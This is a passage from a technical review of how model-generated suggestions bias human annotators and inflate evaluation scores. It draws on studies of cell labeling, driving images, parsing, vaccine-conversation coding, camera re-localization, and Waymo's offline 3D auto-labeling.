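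This comparison has the same weakness as the agreement score, because the test cells came from the dataset that had supplied the suggestions. The planted errors also included as many false labels as deletions, and Marzahl and colleagues point out that this balance may have hidden a bias in the classifier. A labeling model with a blind spot mostly misses objects, and the objects it misses are always of the same kind.

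The team also tried a training loss that gives more weight to cells that many experts marked. With unaided labels, this raised the average accuracy for groups of experts from 87% to 88%. With assisted labels, accuracy stayed at 91%, perhaps because there was little disagreement left to use. Weighting by votes can backfire when all the experts have seen the same suggestions, because a false label that most of them leave in place gets one of the highest weights.

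### Moving boxes on driving images

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues ran their experiment on street images from KITTI. They recruited 120 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and didn't require labeling experience. Each person reviewed a detector's boxes on 15 images, for a total of 1,800 trials. Half of the participants saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders colored from blue to red to show the detector's uncertainty about each box's position.

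People edited uncertain boxes less often than certain ones without the colors, but more often with them. In the team's statistical model, the slope of the log-odds of an edit against the logarithm of the uncertainty was −0.45 without colors and +0.29 with them. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a box's uncertainty lowered the odds of an edit by about 27% without colors and raised them by about 22% with them.

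This better use of attention made the boxes slightly more accurate. The detector's boxes had a mean IoU of 86.9% with the team's own relabeled boxes. Reviewers without colors raised this by 1.4 points to 88.28%, and reviewers with colors raised it to 88.98%, which is 0.7 points higher. Reviewers with colors were also faster, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7.

Neither difference is firmly established. When the team adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the gain in IoU was no longer significant across all images (p = 0.14), although it remained significant on the medium and difficult ones (p = 0.04). The time saving was significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided model that allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.09).

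The detector's boxes fitted better than KITTI's original human labels, which it had learned from and which scored only 84.7%. This result supports model assistance more generally. Individual annotators place edges a little too far in or out, and a detector can average out these errors when they vary. But the result shows better positioning only, because the score leaves out objects without a proposed box.

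The colors can also do harm, because people who saw them edited the blue boxes less often than the other group did. This saves time if the detector's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but it makes reviewers less likely to check a box that the detector misplaced with high confidence. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues recommend regularly checking the accuracy of the estimates and sending some blue boxes to reviewers anyway.

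A missed pedestrian has no box, so there is no border to color. Reviewers who follow the colors might even spend less time on the parts of the image without boxes, and the score wouldn't show this. No group drew boxes without suggestions, so the study measures the effect of the colors but not of the suggestions.

### Answers with and without a proposed class

The relabeling project by Penquitt and colleagues directly tested how a proposed class influences annotators' choices. In its standard procedure, at least 11 annotators see each box with a class proposed by the person who first marked the object, and either confirm it or choose another. For comparison, the team had 11 annotators classify 1,000 randomly chosen objects from each dataset without a proposal, and did the same for each of COCO's 11 groups of classes.

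The table shows the average share of votes for the proposed class in some of these sets. Cityscapes is a driving dataset recorded mainly in German cities.

| Objects | Without proposal | With proposal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
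| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | +3.2 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The proposal had a clear effect on PASCAL VOC and much of COCO, but no apparent effect on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects are and how distinct the classes are. Cityscapes also consists of driving images, but its average shift is almost as large as that in PASCAL VOC, even though many individual objects moved the other way.

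More votes for the proposal don't necessarily mean more errors, since the person who marked the object was often right. The procedure without a proposal also mixed objects of all classes, so annotators couldn't settle into repeating one answer, and each answer took about twice as long. The difference in the table therefore combines the effect of seeing a proposal with the effect of a more monotonous task. Annotators may have been more careful without a proposal partly because they spent more time on each answer.

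### Correcting the votes

Collecting every answer without a proposal would have doubled the time, so Penquitt and colleagues corrected the votes afterwards with a method called CleverLabel. It treats the votes for a proposal as a mixture. Some annotators accept the proposal because they believe it, and of those who don't believe it, a fraction δ accept it anyway. If B is the share who believe it, the share who accept it is

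A = B + δ(1 − B)

A is known from the votes, so we can solve for B. In simplified form, this gives the correction

B = (A − δ)/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.4 and 10 of 11 annotators accept "van", the correction lowers its share from 91% to 85%. If only 7 accept it, its share falls from 64% to 39%, and "van" loses its majority. The method distributes the votes it removes among the other classes. An optional second step takes into account which classes people tend to confuse, such as trucks and cars.

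A correction this strong can overshoot, so the team left the votes unchanged when the proposed class already had less than a chosen share of them. They reasoned that so much disagreement shows real doubt about the object. The team also built a simpler version, CleverLabel Lite, which multiplies the proposed class's share by a factor such as 0.5 and then rescales all shares to add up to 100%. With a factor of 0.5, a proposed class that received 10 of 11 votes ends up with a share of 83%.

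For each dataset, the team tried 371 settings on half of the objects that had votes both with and without a proposal, and kept the setting that brought the corrected votes closest to the votes without a proposal. The excess share of the proposed class fell from 7.0 to 3.2 points in PASCAL VOC and from 16.8 to 7.2 for kitchen items. These figures include the objects used for tuning, so they probably overstate the improvement slightly.

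The correction works better on averages than on single objects. A distance measure that compares the full distribution of votes for each object improved by only 7% in PASCAL VOC and 9% for kitchen items, and by less than 2% in both driving datasets. In its basic form, the method also can't change a unanimous vote. If all 11 annotators accept the proposal, A and B are both 1 whatever the value of δ, so an error that everyone accepts remains uncorrected. Missing objects also remain uncorrected, because there is no box to vote on.

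### Checking numbers in tables

Reviewers of numbers and text face the same choice between accepting and correcting a suggestion, and experiments with them can be much larger. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 is a category of emissions), and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The team wrote all the suggestions so it could control which ones were wrong.

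Each participant saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The results were based on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. The team also varied whether participants had to enter the right value when they rejected a suggestion, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors they could recognize only by knowing the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

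The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of anchoring from that of difficulty. Results for one table suggest that difficulty played a large part. The suggestion for that table was correct, but people needed to know the rules to see why, and only 21% accepted it. Participants who deferred to the suggestions would have accepted it. Driving datasets also have such rules, for example for partly hidden objects, and a reviewer who doesn't know them may reject correct suggestions as well as accept wrong ones.

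Whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all correct didn't affect how careful people were later. The bonus had no effect either. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying as hard as they could, or that the £0.75 bonus may have been too small and too hard to win.

People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the right value, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics.

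In a real labeling job, this trade-off could look better than it is. If only 5% of suggestions are wrong, reviewers have 19 chances to spoil a correct label for every chance to fix a wrong one. A rule that discourages corrections could then raise overall accuracy while letting more of the model's errors through. The effort of drawing a missing box discourages corrections in a similar way, since reviewers have to draw one only if they report that something is missing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person find errors and another fix them.

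Attitudes toward AI also mattered. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favorable view let more errors through and were less accurate, even after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as those who were favorable to AI, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may lean toward trusting AI.

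### Experts marking text

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports the mildest anchoring in these experiments. Experts read short but difficult texts in which students explained how they had diagnosed a patient or a schoolchild's behavior. The experts marked passages where the student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion. Three experts in medicine and two in teaching received suggestions from a model, while two in each field worked without them.

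The advantage of this design over the cell experiment is that it can separate the effect of the suggestions from that of practice, because all of the experts had previously labeled similar texts without suggestions and the control groups kept doing so. The team measured how well each group's labels matched the model's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before the suggestions began, the assisted and control groups differed by no more than 0.03. During the suggestions, the assisted experts' agreement with the model was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than the control groups'.

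Schulz and colleagues consider this bias negligible. An assisted expert and an unassisted one agreed about as well as two unassisted experts did, and both groups used the four labels in similar proportions. The assisted experts also accepted only 54% to 56% of the suggestions, although many of the rejected ones were wrong only in where they started or ended. After the suggestions stopped, some of the extra agreement with the model remained in the medical texts, but almost none did in the teaching texts.

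The control groups also sped up, so the suggestions explain only part of the time savings. In medicine, the assisted experts worked 35% faster than in their earlier labeling, and the control group worked 21% faster. In teaching, the figures were 20% and 11%.

Each group had only two or three people, so one person could change the result. In one phase of the medical task, a single expert's unusual labels lowered agreement within the control group to −0.47. The team didn't deliberately add errors to the suggestions, so the study shows how much the suggestions influenced people overall but not how many wrong ones they accepted.

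In the teaching task, assisted experts agreed with each other more than the control group did. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestions. Two reviewers who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree on a wrong label. Schulz and colleagues also tried giving each expert a separate model trained on that person's earlier labels. Agreement among the assisted experts fell, as it would if they were anchoring to different models. But the personal models were less accurate, and the control group's agreement also fell in that phase.

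Several differences could explain why these experts resisted suggestions better than the pathologists did. Their model was visibly unreliable, and they had instructions to accept only what they would have marked themselves. The software also showed suggestions in gray and required a click to accept one. In the cell experiment, a suggested label stayed unless the expert removed it. Pre-labeled driving images usually work the same way, so a reviewer who does nothing accepts every box and omission. No experiment here varied only this default, so how much it matters is unknown.

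### Reviewers and conditions still to test

None of these experiments used professional reviewers of driving data. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used driving images, but their participants were crowdworkers who spent about 20 minutes on the task. They qualified by improving the boxes on a practice image to a set standard. Professionals would know the labeling rules much better, which should help them catch errors like those that crowdworkers missed in the emissions tables. They might also learn where a particular model tends to fail. But the pathologists were also professionals, and they left most of the false labels in place.

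The experiments were also short. We can learn little from ten tables or 15 images about how people review suggestions in the sixth hour of a shift or the third month of a project. Three wrong suggestions at the start had no lasting effect on the crowdworkers, but a professional who has seen thousands of correct boxes may trust the model in a way that a short experiment can't produce. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both list the short duration as a limitation of their studies.

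Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they would be with a good labeling model. One in five suggested dividing cells was false, and four of the seven emissions figures that counted were wrong. Reviewers who find an error on almost every screen have a reason to keep looking, but they may stop searching the whole of each image if they find only one missing pedestrian in 500 images. If so, c would fall as the labeling model improves, and the remaining omissions would be harder to catch than these experiments suggest.

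Planted deletions may also differ from a model's real misses. A team can delete the label of an obvious pedestrian, whereas a real detector mostly misses the hard ones. The pathology team allowed for this by sorting its deletions by difficulty, and the hard cells had the lowest value of c. For driving, the most useful labels to delete would therefore be those of objects that real labeling models have missed and people have found independently.

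People who review labels for driving data often work with video or lidar scans instead of single images. Video may help when the model misses a pedestrian for only a few frames, because the box disappears and comes back. That cue is missing when the model misses the pedestrian throughout. Lidar could make missed pedestrians even harder to find, since a distant person may appear as only a handful of points.

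An experiment to measure c for driving would give professional reviewers their normal work and tools, with a known set of real pedestrians missing from the suggestions. It would spread the missing pedestrians over whole shifts and randomly assign some images to people who label them unaided. If people working unaided found 60% of these pedestrians and reviewers restored 50%, the experiment would need about 390 of them under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because the same reviewers and scenes would appear repeatedly.

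## Experiments that score a model against labels it helped to make

When a reviewer accepts a model's wrong suggestion, the error enters the reference labels used to score the model. An experiment can measure the effect on the score directly by keeping the model and test data fixed, preparing the labels in several ways, and scoring the model against each version, so that any difference in score must come from the labels.

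Wrong labels can push a score in either direction. Suppose every item has exactly one right answer, and the model earns a point whenever its answer matches the label. It earns an undeserved point when it makes the same mistake as the label, and loses a deserved one when it is right and the label is wrong. Therefore

measured accuracy − true accuracy = P(model and label make the same mistake) − P(model right, label wrong)

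Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If a person made those mistakes without seeing the model's answers, the model might make the same mistake on three of those items and be right on 40, so its measured accuracy would be 3.7 percentage points too low. If all 50 are mistakes that a reviewer accepted from the model, its measured accuracy is 5 points too high. When a model scores higher on assisted labels than on unassisted ones, the scores alone don't show which is closer to its true accuracy. Someone also has to check which label is right wherever the two sets differ.

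### Three sets of labels for 360 sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, did both. Their task was dependency parsing, in which a parser identifies each word's head (the word it depends on) and the word's relation to that head. In "The driver saw a cyclist", both "driver" and "cyclist" depend on "saw", one as its subject and the other as its object. The labeled attachment score is the percentage of words for which the head and the relation are both right.

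This is closer to checking the class of a box than to searching an image for objects. Every word is already on the page and needs a label, so the experiment has no equivalent of a missing object.

The team used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The parsers perform about equally well on standard tests but use different training algorithms, and they assigned the same head and relation to 87% of the words. Both were trained on the same collection of web texts, so the essays differed from their training data, as is common when a team uses an existing model to start labeling a new dataset.

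The annotators were five students who had each already labeled about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many. For each sentence, the team randomly gave each of them one of five jobs:

1. Label the sentence by hand.
2. Review the hand-made labels, which produced the human set.
3. Review Turbo's labels, which produced the Turbo set.
4. Review RBG's labels, which produced the RBG set.
5. Judge the words on which the three sets differed.

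Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a parser had made the labels they were checking. Each line carried a mark that they had to either delete to approve the labels or follow with a correction, whereas the pathologists in the cell experiment could approve a label by doing nothing. Requiring a response on every line should have weakened anchoring, as should the students' experience.

| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
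|---|---|---|
| Human set | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo set | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG set | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers are practically tied on the human set. Turbo leads by 4.3 points on the Turbo set and trails by 3.5 on the RBG set. A team that used either parser to draft its labels would conclude that that parser was clearly better.

Turbo gets 17.7% of the words wrong when scored against the human set but only 10.8% when scored against its own, so more than a third of its measured errors disappear without any change to the parser. About half of the errors disappear for part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb", which a separate program assigned before each parser ran. Berzak and colleagues found the same pattern on versions of the sentences with the learners' mistakes corrected.

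### Gains for one parser and gains for both

Turbo scores 2.13 points higher on the RBG set than on the human set, although it helped make neither. This is a shared gain, which a model gets from labels that another model helped to make. Turbo scores a further 4.74 points higher on its own set, a model-specific gain that only the labeling model gets.

| | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the human set | 82.29 | 82.05 |
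| Shared gain | +2.13 | +2.81 |
| Model-specific gain | +4.74 | +3.01 |
| Score on its own set | 89.16 | 87.87 |

The shared gain makes up about two-fifths of the total on average. It arises because the parsers often give the same answer where the human set has a different one. When a reviewer of RBG's labels accepts such an answer, it also counts as correct for Turbo.

A team can avoid the model-specific gain by testing only models that didn't help make the labels. It may also notice this gain when one of two similar models suddenly scores higher than the other. The shared gain raises both models' scores, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

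For redundant channels, the shared gain is the more dangerous one because it can hide joint failures. If a camera detector and a lidar detector both classify a cyclist as a pedestrian and the reviewer accepted that label, the test counts both errors as correct. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, all of the excess in measured recall was shared.

Turbo and RBG learned from the same texts, so part of the shared gain may come from their training data. The experiment can't show how large the gain would be for two models trained on different data.

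### Which labels the judges preferred

The judges saw the competing labels in random order without knowing where they came from. For heads and relations, they preferred the human set in 58% to 64% of the cases in which it differed from a parser-based set. The preference was much stronger when only one parser had proposed the label that the reviewer approved:

| Who had proposed the approved label | Judges preferred the human head | Judges preferred the human relation |
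|---|---|---|
| Only Turbo | 79% of 122 cases | 81% of 109 |
| Only RBG | 78% of 109 | 78% of 108 |
| Both parsers | 58% of 424 | 52% of 415 |

Most of the model-specific gain therefore did not reflect more accurate parsing. When both parsers had proposed the label, the judges were almost evenly split on relations but still preferred the human heads by a statistically significant margin.

An even split could mean that the parsers were right about half the time, or that both answers were defensible and the judges had to pick one. Either way, the parsers seem to have deserved part of the shared gain. People who label by hand make mistakes, and both parsers lost points on the human set for avoiding them. The parsers' true scores probably lie between their scores on the human set and on the parser-based sets. The judges may also have favored the human labels, since all five students had trained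 together and discussed difficult cases for months.

The Penn Treebank project, which produced the best-known collection of parsed English sentences, had reached the opposite conclusion about quality in 1993. It found that correcting a program's part-of-speech tags was faster than tagging by hand and gave better results. Berzak and colleagues' hand-made labels came out ahead after a second person reviewed them, but this took two people per sentence, while each parser-based set took one. Their experiment shows that people can make better labels than reviewers of a parser's output do, but not that they would with the same amount of work.

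The team also had people label 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's standard test set without a parser. After a round of review, two independent versions had the same part-of-speech tag for 95.65% of the words. The best programs had scored over 97% on that test set for more than a decade. A program can legitimately score above the human agreement rate, because two people who each make occasional mistakes will disagree more often than either is wrong. But the Penn Treebank's tags began as a program's output, which may have inflated the programs' scores and contributed to the difference.

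Berzak and colleagues suggest saving time by having people review the labels on which several parsers agree and make the rest from scratch. This suits parsing, where agreement between the parsers was a sign of quality. In object detection, the same method would leave out any pedestrian that all the detectors miss.

### Language-model suggestions for a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a similar comparison with crowdworkers, using 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", or none. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

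One group worked unaided, while other groups saw labels suggested by either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston. Their published abstract gives 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, but a longer version of the paper gives 410 annotators.

The team scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and omitted ones. The table shows the averages over the 20 labels:

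| Model | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns. The gain varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for a label about trust in community organizations but stayed at 0.81 for one about life after the pandemic.

Requiring a majority didn't prevent the shift. Majorities of annotators who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it had suggested, while majorities who had seen them chose 81% to 87%. All five annotators agreed on a suggested label 8% of the time without suggestions, and 38% when the software had highlighted the suggested labels.

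The label "basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts in the unaided set and to 19 in a set made with GPT-4's suggestions. That moved the label from the rarest personal motivation for vaccination to a tie for second place, so a researcher using the assisted labels could draw a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

GPT-4's suggestions also didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, although part of the extra time went into rating how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw the suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group.

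Schroeder and colleagues didn't score either model against labels made with the other's suggestions, so we can't divide the increase into shared and model-specific gains. They did score Llama against GPT-4's own labels, which no human had reviewed, and it reached 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unaided human labels. A team that used GPT-4 as an auto-labeler would therefore have overestimated how well Llama matches human annotators.

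*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect when one language model grades the answers of others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. These two grading errors correspond to the two terms of the formula at the start of this section.

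We shouldn't assume that the increase of more than 0.3 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment would carry over to object detection. Unaided annotators often disagreed about the conversations, so their majority label isn't a reliable standard, and a score of 0.79 may be no further from the truth than one of 0.47. People choosing among 20 labels can also forget one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it.

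Whether a pedestrian is on the road, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the annotators think. People who look at the right spot will mostly agree, so a suggestion is less likely to sway them. But this agreement doesn't help when nobody notices the pedestrian. Some decisions in driving data are also more like the conversation task, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist.

### Reference labels made by an algorithm

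For some tasks, people can't make the labels. In camera re-localization, a program receives a photo of a place it has already mapped and works out where the camera was and which way it was pointing. Robots and self-driving cars use this to find their position. Nobody can judge a camera's position to the centimeter from a photo, so most datasets take it from a reference algorithm.

Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of labeling algorithm affects which methods score best in *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*. One dataset they used, 7Scenes, covers seven indoor scenes. Its original labels came from an algorithm that tracks a depth camera by fitting its distance measurements to a 3D model of the room. The team made a second set of labels for the same images with structure from motion, which matches distinctive points across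 many photos and calculates the camera positions that best explain where those points appear.

The two sets of labels differ by only a few centimeters, but the usual test counts a result as correct only if it is within 5 centimeters and 5 degrees of the label. The table shows the share of correct results for two methods:

| Method | Depth-based labels | Structure-from-motion labels |
|---|---|---|
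| Active Search, which matches points in photos | 68.7% | 98.5% |
| DSAC* with depth data | 94.7% | 95.3% |

Active Search, then almost ten years old, rose from last place to first. DSAC* with depth data fell from first place to near the bottom because the methods that use only photos overtook it, though its own score hardly changed.

In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, judges could decide which labels were better, but here neither set is clearly more accurate. The structure-from-motion labels fit the points in the photos better, while the depth-based labels align the distance measurements better, so each set is better by the criterion its algorithm optimizes.

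Brachmann and colleagues retrained the methods or rebuilt their maps for each set of labels, so the methods were not entirely fixed either. In one variation, however, they kept the original training labels and adjusted only the test labels toward the structure-from-motion criterion. Active Search's score rose from 68.7% to 79.5%, and the score of DSAC* with depth data fell from 94.7% to 93.2%, which cut the gap between the two methods from 26 points to 14.

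These results call into question earlier comparisons in which learned methods and methods with depth data had seemed superior indoors, while classical point matching had done better outdoors. The indoor labels usually came from depth-based algorithms and the outdoor labels from structure from motion, so similarity to the reference algorithm may explain part of a pattern that researchers had attributed to differences between rooms and streets.

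This experiment favors methods that work like the reference algorithm. Something similar could happen in a comparison of a camera detector and a lidar detector. If an auto-labeler uses lidar to place its boxes, its small position errors will probably resemble the lidar detector's more than the camera detector's. A test with a strict IoU threshold would then favor the lidar detector.

Brachmann and colleagues see no complete solution. They suggest publishing several versions of the reference labels, comparing only methods that are similarly close to the reference algorithm, or using a threshold loose enough that the differences between versions don't matter. A looser threshold would also help with slightly misplaced boxes, but not with missing ones.

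The reference algorithm can also make much larger errors. *ImLoc* (2026) describes a case in which structure from motion gave similar positions to two photos that look alike but show different parts of a building. A method that confused the same two views would be scored as correct.

Software-generated labels may have made the most accurate model in a brain-imaging study look like the worst. In *SIAM*, Valabregue, Khemir and colleagues (2026) compare their model with four others that outline structures in brain scans. For the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, their model had the highest overlap score against hand-drawn labels, at 90.2% compared with 85.1% to 87.9% for the others. It had the lowest score against labels from FreeSurfer, a widely used program, at 86.8% compared with 88.0% to 89.2%.

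FreeSurfer consistently includes part of a neighboring structure in the putamen. The four other models had learned mainly from labels derived from FreeSurfer, so they reproduced the error and it was scored as correct. In the pedestrian example, the camera detector with its own complete labels had the same disadvantage. Valabregue and colleagues also point out that researchers often treat this FreeSurfer-labeled dataset as hand-labeled, although people hand-labeled only other parts of it.

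The comparison is weaker than the parsing experiment because the two sets of labels cover different scans. The new model may also have had an advantage on the hand-drawn labels. Five of the six brains it was trained on had putamen outlines that began as the output of another program, which had been trained on an extended version of the same hand-labeled dataset.

### The closest experiments on images and driving

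No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on object detection or driving in 2025 or 2026 that scores the same detectors against both unaided labels and labels they helped to make. Penquitt and colleagues came close when they collected votes with and without a proposed class, but they measured only the shift in the labels, not its effect on a detector's score.

*Weakly Supervised Panoptic Segmentation for Defect-Based Grading of Fresh Produce* (Knott, Odion and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model against two sets of image labels. For the first set, an expert drew boxes around 1,440 bruises and scars in 476 photos of bananas, and SAM, an earlier version of SAM 3, outlined the defect in each box. For the second set, the expert outlined the defects by hand. The team trained the model on SAM's outlines.

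The model's average precision was 23.1% against SAM's outlines and 21.7% against the hand-drawn ones. With a larger version of SAM, the figures were 24.2% and 22.2%. These gaps are no larger than the variation between the test runs, so the inflation was small at most. But the expert had already found every defect and SAM only outlined them, so no defect could be left out of the labels because SAM failed to detect it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of slightly misplaced outlines.

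The closest work on driving data is *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), which trained four detectors on 941 automatically labeled frames and tested them on 86 frames labeled by hand. It also compared the auto-labels with hand-made labels on held-out scenes, and they reached an mAP of 63.9% overall and an average precision of only 51.7% for pedestrians. All four detectors scored higher than the auto-labels.

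The researchers thus had two sets of labels for the same scenes and four detectors to score. They could have measured the effect directly by also scoring the detectors against the auto-labels. The scores might even have been lower, because correct detections of pedestrians missing from the auto-labels would count as false alarms. To measure the risk for redundant channels, the researchers would also have needed to count the pedestrians that several detectors missed together, once using the auto-labels and once using the hand-made labels.

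## Offline auto-labeling for driving and its measured accuracy

An auto-labeler for driving usually runs after the drive, so it can spend minutes on a few seconds of recording and use later sensor data to work out where an object was earlier. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), Qi, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, described 3D Auto Labeling, a system whose design many later systems share.

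### From a recording to a set of boxes

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each marking a spot where the laser hit a surface. Qi and colleagues used the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 recordings that each last about 20 seconds, with ten scans per second. Their pipeline turns a recording into labels in five steps:

1. A detector searches each scan for objects, with the four previous scans overlaid to make the cloud denser. It repeats the search with the cloud rotated to ten different angles and merges the results.
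2. A tracker discards detections with a score below 0.1 and links the rest from scan to scan, so that each object has one identity and one path.
3. For each tracked object, the software cuts out the lidar points in and just around its boxes, from every scan in which it has a box.
4. A simple classifier decides from the path whether a vehicle stood still throughout the recording, and it is right more than 99% of the time. All pedestrians count as moving.
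5. A network refines the boxes. For a parked car, it merges the points from all scans and fits a single box. For a moving object, it fits a new box in each scan, using the points from two scans before to two scans after and the object's path over a much longer period.

One graphics processor takes about 15 minutes to run the detector on a 20-second recording. Tracking and refinement add only 28 seconds.

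### What later scans add

Lidar on a passing car first hits the rear of a parked van, then its side and finally its front. A single scan shows only part of the van, so the software has to estimate where the van ends. With the whole recording, the software can fit a box to the van from the best view and apply that box to every scan.

Qi and colleagues tested how much this helps by running the refinement step without later scans. The table shows the share of vehicle boxes that reached an IoU of 0.8 with the reference labels:

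| Scans available for refinement | Parked vehicles | Moving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later ones | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| Earlier ones only | 49.2% | 62.7% |

For parked vehicles, much of the benefit came from choosing the best view. A version that could choose its starting box from the whole recording, but used points from only one scan, reached 50.3%, slightly better than a version that used points from all earlier scans.

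The next table shows average precision (AP), the single-class score that mAP averages over classes. The usual IoU thresholds in this dataset are 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians.

| Method | Vehicles, IoU 0.7 | Vehicles, IoU 0.8 | Pedestrians, IoU 0.5 | Pedestrians, IoU 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with one scan | 74.6% | 43.3% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Detector with five scans and ten rotations | 79.7% | 49.4% | 81.8% | 60.6% |
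| Whole pipeline | 84.5% | 57.8% | 82.9% | 63.7% |

Tracking and refinement added 8.4 points for vehicles at the strict threshold but only 1.1 for pedestrians at the loose one. In a comparison of the boxes from above, which ignores height, the pedestrian gain at the loose threshold was just 0.4 points. We would expect this pattern if refinement mostly improves the position of boxes and finds few new objects.

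### Objects that never get a track

Refinement works on tracks, which need at least one detection. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only some scans, software that has the whole recording can fill the gaps. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every scan, the software has no points to gather and no box to refine.

In *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?*, Xie, Lisus and Barfoot (2026) auto-labeled the vehicles in 643 km of driving and compared the labels with human ones on 749 frames from an earlier dataset. Their final refinement step, which joined broken tracks and smoothed their paths, reduced the number of missed boxes by about a third, from 2,255 to 1,481. They note that this step can't recover a vehicle the detector never detects.

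A detector can miss the same object throughout a long recording because its errors in successive scans are no more independent than those of two channels trained on the same labels. If it missed a pedestrian in half of all scans and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in 20 scans, or two seconds, would be about one in a million. But a detector that doesn't recognize a person sitting down may miss that person in all 200 scans. Qi and colleagues list sitting pedestrians among the objects their system missed, along with objects that were mostly hidden.

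They also replaced their tracker with an ideal one that used the reference labels to link detections correctly. AP for pedestrians rose only from 82.9% to 83.0%. They conclude that detecting pedestrians has more room for improvement than linking the detections.

Filters can remove objects that the detector has found. Xie and colleagues ran two detectors in several configurations to get 12 sets of boxes per scan, then dropped any group of boxes supported by fewer than three sets. They later kept only tracks with a score of at least 0.8. Both filters remove false alarms, but hard-to-see objects are also more likely to fail them.

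### The comparison with human labelers

Qi and colleagues had people relabel five randomly chosen recordings, or about 100 seconds of driving. Three experienced labelers worked independently on each recording, and 12 people took part in all. The study covered only vehicles. Both the new human labels and the auto-labels were then scored against the dataset's published labels:

| Labels | AP, IoU 0.7 | AP, IoU 0.8 | AP from above, IoU 0.7 | AP from above, IoU 0.8 |
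|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86.45% | 60.49% | 93.86% | 86.27% |
| 3D Auto Labeling | 85.37% | 56.93% | 92.80% | 87.55% |

The auto-labeler agreed with the published labels about as well as another experienced person did, which Qi and colleagues describe as being on par with human labels. It had learned from 798 other recordings in the same dataset, which people had labeled under the same rules. If no lidar pulse hit a vehicle, the published labels, the relabelers and the auto-labeler could all omit it without affecting the scores.

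Part of that agreement concerns labeling conventions. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a Toyota Prius in the Waymo dataset whose label is 0.4 meters wider than the car's factory width because the label includes the side mirrors. A person has to remember such a convention, which an auto-labeler can learn from thousands of examples. The paper also traces a small number of apparent model errors in a private dataset to poor human labels.

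The scores also depend heavily on exact box placement. The relabelers' boxes had an average IoU of only 81% with the published ones, so many careful human boxes must have failed the 0.8 test. AP also requires a confidence score for each box, which people don't give. Qi and colleagues used the number of lidar points in the box instead, so the human AP might have been higher or lower with a better ranking.

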